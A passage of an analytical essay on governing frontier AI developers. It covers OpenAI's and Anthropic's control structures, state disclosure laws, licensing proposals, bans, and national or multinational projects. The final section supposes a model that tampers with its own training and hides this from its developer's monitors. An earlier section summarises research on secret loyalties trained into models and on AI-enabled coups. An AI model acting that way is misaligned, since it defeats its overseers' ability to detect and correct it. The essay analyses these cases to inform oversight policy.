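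Fried and Reiter argue that in both cases, guardians whom investors couldn't remove harmed or endangered those investors and set back their own mission. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, most of the directors who distrusted him left, and several safety-minded researchers left later. This is a useful warning, but it rests on two companies, and the researchers might have left anyway. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

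### The conditions of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with no profit cap. The nonprofit would keep a large shareholding but lose control. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on ending the cap. But the plan needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates. They insisted that the nonprofit stay in control.

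The cap disappeared in October 2025. In return, the attorneys general obtained several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
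- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.

The Foundation owns only 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, so its control comes from these special rights. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period, but the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements.

The second condition goes further than ordinary public benefit law. An OpenAI director who blocks a dangerous model doesn't have to argue that the danger outweighed the lost profit, because profit isn't supposed to count. It's less clear that a director would block one. Nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

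Two members of the Foundation's board are partly separate from the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has no seat on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, observes the company's board without a vote.

Under OpenAI's own rules, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates then makes the first decision on whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but it depends on management to tell it what is happening. Murati testified that Altman misled her about a safety review, which shows why this dependence is a weakness.

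Fried says in Gioino (2026, *Harvard Law*) that the directors are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023. He means this as a warning to investors, but for people worried about dangerous AI, the purpose of the arrangement is to have directors whom investors can't remove. The more important change since 2023 is the role of the attorneys general. A board under pressure could once have bargained away its powers, but now it would need both attorneys general to agree before it could abolish the committee. Employees can still threaten to leave, though, which the conditions don't address.

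### Musk's lawsuit and the postponed listing

Elon Musk sued in 2024 to hold OpenAI to its original mission, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a founding agreement. He withdrew that suit in June and filed a similar one in August, and a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. The case didn't restrain the company, but it did make former directors testify publicly about whether Altman had misled them. Unlike the attorneys general, Musk had a conflict of interest in enforcing a charitable mission, because he runs a competitor and would have benefited from a court order that slowed OpenAI down.

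In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. Berkowitz reports that he said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Private companies don't have to watch a daily share price, but they also publish less about themselves, and Aprill already finds it hard to tell how well OpenAI governs itself.

Private companies face pressure from investors too. SoftBank demanded a change in OpenAI's structure even though OpenAI wasn't publicly traded. Fried says that if the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to list at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement.

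### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who are not supposed to have any financial interest in the company. Its main power is to choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a legal account of the design, describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve a purpose rather than to enrich particular people. The trustees hold a class of shares, Class T, that pays them nothing. These shares at first let the trustees elect one of five directors and now let them elect four of seven.

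The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who works in global health; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four became known for work on AI safety, and they might have to judge technical arguments on which Anthropic's own researchers disagree.

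Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. The Trust would have to do this through the board, because Class T stock has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule management.

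The trustees get advance notice of certain actions so they have time to respond. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. But the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board over a release. OpenAI's committee has a clearer power to stop a product than Anthropic's Trust does.

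The Trust's board majority is also weaker than it looks, because one of its four seats belongs to a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's choice for that seat, or refuse to let the Trust remove that director when no misconduct is alleged. If it does, Anthropic's employees vote on the matter.

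| Seats on the board | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust |
| 1 | The Trust, unless the nominating committee objects and employees vote |
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |

In a conflict between the Trust and the founders, each side can therefore count on three seats, and employees might decide the seventh. This is probably what Mowshowitz means by saying that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

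The Trust was slow to use even the power it had. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the board still had a vacancy in late October. For months, the Trust's directors had no majority, because the Trust and the shareholders had each chosen three of the six remaining directors. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties on most matters.

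### The founders' share and the stock market

The Trust's critics used to worry mainly about investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust under rules that Anthropic hadn't published. Fried and Reiter call the same provision a "kill switch" because it lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. Fried thinks this makes the arrangement workable, because guardians who fear dismissal will back down before they do too much damage, but it also makes them less able to protect the public.

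The October filing gave the founders much more protection from investors. It created a single Class F share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Wise (2026) writes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that "no one will be able to outvote" the seven. The founders decide among themselves how to vote, so four who agree can control the result. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes.

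Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so without the special share he would have had little say after the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the filing sets out five classes of common stock and that the public can buy only one. Business partners mainly hold another class, which has no votes. Employees receive shares that pay nothing but let them vote on a few matters.

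The founders' control isn't permanent. After most of them have left, the Class F share disappears and the board splits into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Hostile shareholders could then replace only about a third of the directors they elect in any year, and the Trust would have the most power on the board. Until then, Anthropic's caution depends mainly on seven people whom the public can't remove. They can resist investors who want a faster release, but also anyone who wants a slower one, unless the Trust's directors act together.

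Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 and rose from $83 to $88.91 by the close on 20 November. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. Mowshowitz puts its earlier cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The cash and the sale proceeds together would cover less than a third of those commitments, so Anthropic still needs a lot of revenue or further funding.

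Suppliers therefore have influence beyond their votes. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. Google bought $10 billion of shares, and the financing Anthropic could later request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Neither company can outvote the founders, but Microsoft influenced OpenAI in 2023 without needing votes.

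### What Anthropic may give up for safety

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can tell shareholders that it delayed a model to protect the public. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore those interests on safety issues. Shareholders would probably still find it hard to win a lawsuit against Anthropic's directors over a reasonable delay. The founders' votes and the Trust's board seats would also make it hard for shareholders to replace those directors.

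The cost of a delay is a more serious constraint than the law. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz says was 45% more than in the previous quarter. If revenue kept growing at that rate, a delay that set the business back by one month would reduce monthly revenue by about 12%. Shareholders might forgive this once, but would be less patient if rivals used the month to win Anthropic's customers.

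Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic says it will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the industry does too. It also tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve its own AI. The 14-day wait announced a month later goes slightly beyond this, but the company gives up little by waiting.

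A blunter filing would have better protected the company's freedom to stop. Investors can hardly complain about a six-month halt if the company warned them of one before they bought shares, but they have more reason to feel misled if they bought because it sounded normal. Anthropic has also contributed 5% in stock to a public benefit fund, which Amodei lists among its costly decisions. The contribution gives the public a share of the money without slowing the company down.

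### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the Foundation or the Trust. Alphabet is an ordinary listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021. Alphabet's income is large enough that DeepMind doesn't need to satisfy new investors every few months, which could make caution easier. But if Alphabet's managers want to release a model, nobody at DeepMind has a separate legal power to stop them.

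Musk's xAI was a public benefit corporation for about a year before it dropped that status in 2024. Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. He could quickly halt the company's AI work if he decided it was too dangerous, but nobody could force him to. Anthropic's founders have a weaker form of the same power, although they have to agree with one another and the Trust can elect directors against their wishes.

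### Employees as a check

Employees settled the 2023 crisis without a formal vote. How a company pays its employees affects which side they take. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an article in the Harvard Law Review, calls employees with shares "superstakeholders" who will tend to care more about profit than about a social mission. The letter from OpenAI's staff fits that prediction, but it doesn't prove that money was the reason, because the staff may also have trusted Altman or wanted to keep their team together.

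OpenAI also used shares to discourage criticism. Until May 2024, departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to disparage the company. Altman apologised after the press revealed the practice, and OpenAI abandoned it. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to punish people who warn the public about risks.

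When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, outsiders had reason to listen because he had worked at both companies he criticised. Within two weeks, the heads of four developers endorsed a slower pace, but they were also under pressure from Congress, so it isn't clear how much Coxon contributed. His departure also left one fewer critic inside Anthropic, which is the drawback that worries Scott Alexander.

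A worried employee can report a danger without resigning. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The strongest protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models might fall outside it. Authorities who receive a report also need the power and the will to act on it.

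The listing may change how Anthropic's staff behave. Employees who can sell their shares at any time have less to lose by resigning, and can put their money elsewhere before supporting a costly delay. Those who keep their shares will see every day how much a cautious decision has cost them. Their votes could settle a dispute between the founders and the Trust, so the outcome could depend heavily on how many employees sell.

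### Has any of this stopped a product?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that a drift from mission towards profit may be "inevitable" in these companies. OpenAI's history partly supports this. In 2015 it promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It dropped that phrase in 2019, when it accepted investors, and removed the limit on their profits in 2025. It also took the word "safely" out of its mission statement, though Fried doubts that this matters much, since the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. Their intervention also reversed OpenAI's plan to take control from the nonprofit, which shows that drift isn't always one-way.

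Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. It dropped its promise to pause, but it also held back its Mythos model and accepted evaluators it couldn't silence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's structure, but in December the shares had traded for only about two weeks.

No board, trust or safety committee is publicly known to have stopped or delayed an AI product against investors' wishes. OpenAI's managers ordered its pauses in 2026, and Anthropic's managers postponed its next model. Google was an ordinary listed company when it held back its chatbots before ChatGPT appeared. The attorneys general blocked a change in who controlled OpenAI, which the company and some investors wanted, but this did not stop a product. The closest case is Ben & Jerry's, whose directors decided to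 withdraw a product against the owner's wishes, but the owner reversed their decision.

A veto can also work without anyone using it. Managers who expect the safety committee to reject a model may test it for another month before asking for approval, and outsiders would see only a slightly later release. Without more information, outsiders can't tell whether managers respect the committee or ignore it. OpenAI could make the committee's influence visible by publishing how often it demands changes and how long those changes delay a release.

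Even an effective veto would cover only one company. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into the profitable business that a guarded company gives up for its mission. Companies also have little reason to adopt guardians voluntarily. Sutskever and Murati both went through OpenAI's 2023 crisis and later founded AI companies, but neither created a body that could overrule investors.

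## Public authority over AI projects: licences, bans and state or shared ownership

A safety committee or a trust that appoints directors still leaves the decision with people whom the public didn't choose and can't remove. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication and has spent years criticising technology executives' manifestos, objects to this even when the company is careful. He grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he wrote in September about slowing down, but adds that Amodei also runs the company that is winning the race and wasn't worried enough to delay selling its shares. Karpf expects him to revise any proposal that gets in Anthropic's way.

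### Why a careful company may not be enough

Karpf argues that the pay gap between embedded evaluators and Anthropic's staff threatens the evaluators' independence. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that evaluators earning a fifth of that for similar work alongside its staff will eventually apply for jobs there. Matching the salaries, in his view, would mean taking money from the people who fund Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed, and argues that evaluators need legal authority, as bank supervisors have. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that evaluators can be independent without that authority, at least for a while.

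Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had asked in June for a law letting the government block models, including Anthropic's. Karpf's better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that people who would suffer from a mistake have a claim to a say in the decision, and that understanding the technology better doesn't give a company the right to decide for them. Häggström made a similar demand of Bostrom, asking for the consent of most of the world's population.

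In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults took that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said AI was developing too slowly. The poll gives legislators little guidance on what to do, since someone worried about jobs and someone worried about extinction could give the same answer. Leaving the decision to elected officials also may not produce the pace most voters want. Trump rejected a slowdown in September for fear of losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), although most Americans apparently wanted one.

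### What governments might get wrong

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he says that if a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A company can rewrite its policy quickly, but Congress may need years to amend a law.

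A government can hire experts or authorise outside evaluators who have the knowledge it lacks, but it is harder to stop an industry from shaping the rules. Strict rules give incumbents an advantage, and the article in EconoTimes points out that a slowdown would also give the leading companies time to earn back what they have spent. The article cites the Boeing 737 Max, which killed 346 people in two crashes, as a failure of self-regulation, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. But the United States had an aviation regulator at the time, and it had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing's own employees.

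Governments could also abuse AI, and Amodei's fears about surveillance and autonomous weapons extend to democracies. He concludes that society can't safely entrust AI entirely to governments or to companies, and that each needs checks on its power. This is a strong argument against giving a government exclusive control of the best model, but a weaker one against an agency that can only refuse permission to release a model, since that agency wouldn't gain military power. It could still punish a company that had annoyed the president, and Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic has already clashed with the Department of War, and in the reply to critics that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei lists that clash among the decisions that cost the company money.

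### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, already in force, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. CalMatters (2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

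The law also covers models that only the company's staff use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. This is useful because agents can cause damage before any release, as OpenAI's did in July. But the public won't see the summaries or the incident reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. Instead, the state publishes an anonymised annual account of incidents. Officials can share individual reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm.

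New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further in checking companies' claims. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), its law is the first in any state to require independent annual audits of large frontier developers. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

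These laws give legislators evidence for stricter rules and make it riskier for a company to lie, but none of them creates an office that can order a developer not to release a model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who knows that a published safety claim is false can therefore report a breach of the law, which is a firmer basis for a complaint than a disagreement with management.

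### Approval before release

Amodei supported disclosure laws while the dangers were still uncertain, but by June he thought binding rules were due, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. This tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei adds that future models may resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need harsher rules.

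A new airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator certifies it, so it stays on the ground if the regulator is overworked or undecided. AI law could work the same way, or it could only give the government a power to block models, which would allow a model to be released while the regulator was undecided. Accelerationists have good reason to prefer the blocking power, since an agency that fears blame might delay a useful model for years. People who think a single bad release could be irreversible have equally good reason to prefer mandatory certification.

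A draft White House executive order would have required a 90-day review before release, The Next Web reports, but Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May 2026 because he feared it would weaken America's competitive advantage. The order he signed on 2 June is voluntary. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump writes that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

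Under the review, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected partners (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. The plan also exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

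The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Using these centres would partly answer Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators, though they would still have to compete with AI companies for staff.

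The European Union has a stronger power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue on a developer that refuses. That could keep a model out of a very large market, but it couldn't stop an American company from releasing the model at home or using it for research.

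### The bill that leaked

Congress had passed nothing comparable by December. The main proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its system of independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, in which a developer's duties depend on its size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

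Anthropic had meanwhile been showing a few congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that outside evaluators would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. If the Department of Commerce wanted to stop a model, it would have to ask a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

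The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

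The word "imminent" is hard to apply to misalignment. Suppose evaluators find a 1% chance that a model will kill a million people within the next two years. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but a company's lawyers could argue that no harm is imminent. If the department waited until the model had begun to act, a court order might come too late.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects other objections. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the least demanding ones might win the most business. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of releasing the model. The draft would also stop states from suspending models because of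 catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode concluded that a dangerous model might become harder to block than under existing law.

Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's fear of a capricious executive branch. If so, the strict test has a legitimate purpose, because a looser one could let an administration shut down a company it disliked. But a bill could protect companies from that without making emergencies so hard to prove. For example, it could let the department impose a two-week hold that would lapse unless a court extended it. A hostile official could then stop a company for no more than two weeks without a court's agreement.

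Hashim also says the draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it didn't contain everything the company wanted in law, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company tells Congress what it will settle for when it circulates a bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Rewriting only that part would not change the test for blocking a model.

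### Bans and a lawsuit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Unlike a release licence, a ban applies while a company is still building the model, so it could prevent an accident inside a laboratory. Officials would not have to judge each model's safety, but they would need to define superintelligence well enough to recognise a project heading towards it.

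Inspectors could check compliance with an American ban by monitoring chips and data centres, as they might under a pacing agreement, but the ban wouldn't apply to China. Team Human, a new public movement described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), therefore demands an international agreement to slow down. Sanders's bill hasn't passed, so no American law forbids building superintelligence.

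On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the threat AI poses to humanity.

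The suit doesn't need Congress to act. But private plaintiffs under this law normally have to show that they have already lost money or property, which is hard to do when their main complaint is about a future catastrophe. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry that elected officials have chosen to encourage. Even an unsuccessful suit could force companies to hand over internal documents. But executives may speak less openly about danger if plaintiffs can quote them in court, and Soares and others want them to speak more plainly.

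### One national project

The US government could merge competing American AI projects into one, which would go further than regulating the race between them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought the dangers would be much easier to manage with a lead of one or two years than with one of one or two months. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

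If American developers merged, they would no longer need to trust one another. The merged project could pause without a pacing agreement or an exemption from competition law, and its nearest rival would be a Chinese developer perhaps eight months behind, rather than a San Francisco company a few weeks behind. A merger would also reduce duplicated work. If three companies each use 100 units of computing power on nearly the same experiments, a merged project could run them once and have up to 200 units left over, which its leaders could use for safety or to go faster.

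Whether the larger lead would make anyone safer depends on how China reacted. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's level of safety is D/e, where D is its advantage over the follower and e is how much the follower dreads losing. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger raises D from 0.1 to 0.3 while e stays at 0.5. Safety then triples from 0.2 to 0.6. But China might see a government project as a weapons programme, and if that raised e to 1, safety would reach only 0.3. China could also merge its own laboratories or try harder to steal the project's model. A merger could therefore end the race between domestic laboratories but lose much of its safety benefit in the race with China.

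In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought tentatively opposed merging Western AGI projects, mainly because a merger would concentrate so much power in one organisation. They thought its effects on security and on the race with China could be good or bad.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how someone might use that power. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace officials as well as soldiers, so nobody would be left to refuse an order. Someone could also train secret loyalties into models that the army and the civil service later adopt, or reserve the most capable models for a small group that uses them to plan, hack and persuade. A lone project would make exclusive access easier to get, because nobody else would have a comparable model to detect or resist a plot.

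More projects also mean more leaders who might try to seize power, so competition isn't automatically safer. If each of four independent projects has a 5% chance of having a leader who would try, the chance that at least one does is about 18.5%.

| Arrangement | Chance of an attempt | Chance it succeeds | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Four projects, with rivals that resist well | 18.5% | 10% | 1.9% |
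| Four projects, with rivals that resist poorly | 18.5% | 30% | 5.6% |

With these invented figures, four projects are safer only if rivals keep the chance of success below about 16%. That seems plausible while the companies are a few months apart, but it would be much less plausible if recursive self-improvement turned a short lead into an enormous gap in ability.

A merged project would also lose some ordinary checks. A researcher who leaves Anthropic today can join a competitor and criticise Anthropic in public, but one who left a classified national project would have no domestic competitor to join and might be committing a crime by making the same criticism. Davidson and his co-authors want rules against using AI to help with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and access to strong models for several institutions so that no group has a monopoly. A single project could adopt all of these,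 but it would have to accept them before it became too powerful for Congress or the courts to impose them.

### A project shared between countries

Several governments could own the project jointly, which would make it harder for any one of them to misuse it. People often suggest CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and each member has one vote. But CERN's founding treaty forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. A superintelligence project could hardly publish its methods without helping every rival, and governments would want to know about its military uses even if they promised not to pursue them.

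In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, with a moratorium on such work everywhere else. This would end the race if it worked, but governments would have to enforce the moratorium worldwide and trust the one laboratory exempt from it.

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest a different precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, built a global network of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States began with 61 out of 100. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held, which initially meant 73.5. The United States therefore needed the support of allies with at least 12.5 votes, while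 the other members, with 39 votes between them, could not decide anything without the United States.

A leading country is more likely to accept this arrangement than one vote per member, because it keeps a veto even though it gives up the power to act alone. Its partners could offer something in return, since Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean companies supply much of what advanced chipmaking needs. But the protection against abuse would be modest, because in an AI project with the same rules, an American president would need only one or two compliant allies.

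Intelsat also didn't include its founders' main rival, the Soviet Union, which stayed out and helped to set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A Western AI project would probably not include China either. In the autumn of 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even after progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei proposes a looser coalition in which democracies share chips and safety rules, deny the chips to outsiders, and gradually admit countries that meet their standards. Each member would keep its own companies and full authority over them, so the coalition would neither combine the competing projects nor end the race.

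### A fault found two weeks before release

Suppose researchers at a frontier developer discover that a model has been trying to change its own training and hiding the attempts from the company's monitors. Nobody has been hurt. The company plans to release the model in 14 days, and thousands of copies are already working on its internal network. The managers could stop the release themselves, and the board could overrule them if they told it about the discovery. The table shows how much the outcome would differ between these arrangements if the managers wanted to go ahead.

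| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who outside the project learns, and when | Who outside can stop the release | If nobody outside acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | A state office, by day 15, if the fault is a reportable incident | Nobody | Release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | The state, by day 3, if the fault is a reportable incident | Nobody | Release |
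| Illinois's audits | Start in 2028 | An auditor, perhaps months later | Nobody | Release |
| White House vetting | Voluntary | Federal agencies, if the company tells them | Nobody | Release |
| European AI Act | In force | The Commission, around the release date, if the company has signed the code of practice | The Commission, within the EU | Release |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Draft | The Department of Commerce, within 72 hours of a completed evaluation that finds an imminent risk | A federal court | Release |
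| Licence on the aviation model | Idea | The tester and the agency, before approval | The agency | No release |
| Sanders's bill | Proposed | Inspectors, if they find a forbidden project | The government, even during training | No lawful release, if the ban covers the model |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Pending | The plaintiffs, if someone tells them or the court orders disclosure | The court | Release |
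| National project | Idea | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps nobody | Whatever the project's leaders decide |
| Project on Intelsat's voting rules | Idea | Member governments, if the project must tell them | The United States, or others with more than 26.5 votes | No release |

California's reporting deadline could fall one day after the release. That deadline may not apply, because the law counts this kind of deception as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If researchers found the fault in such a test, state officials might first learn of it from a quarterly summary. New York's deadline would fall 11 days before the release, but officials could use that time only to persuade the company or warn other authorities.

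Suppose an evaluator working under the leaked bill starts on the day of the discovery, takes a week, and reports three days later. The Department of Commerce would then have four days before the release to prepare its case and convince a judge. It could still seek a suspension after the release, but copies of an open model would already be on other people's computers. The department would also have to prove an imminent danger when its only evidence was that the model had deceived its makers, and the company could reply that it had found the problem and was watching for it.

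Under a licensing system, the model would stay unreleased until the company had explained the fault and shown that it had repaired it, so the agency wouldn't have to win that argument by day 14. This works only if the agency hears about the fault. A company that had already passed its tests might be tempted to say nothing, so the licence would need to require it to report new findings, protect employees who report them, and let evaluators see its internal work.

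A national project could respond to a fault fastest of all. If the officials in charge took the fault seriously, they could stop the release within an hour, with no competitor to take their customers. But they could also go ahead with the release if they believed China was about to overtake them, and the public might never learn that the officials had a choice.

Stopping the release would not stop the thousands of copies already working inside the company. A release licence covers them only if the law treats large-scale internal use as a release. Otherwise, the company could use the model to help build its successor during the weeks it waits for approval.
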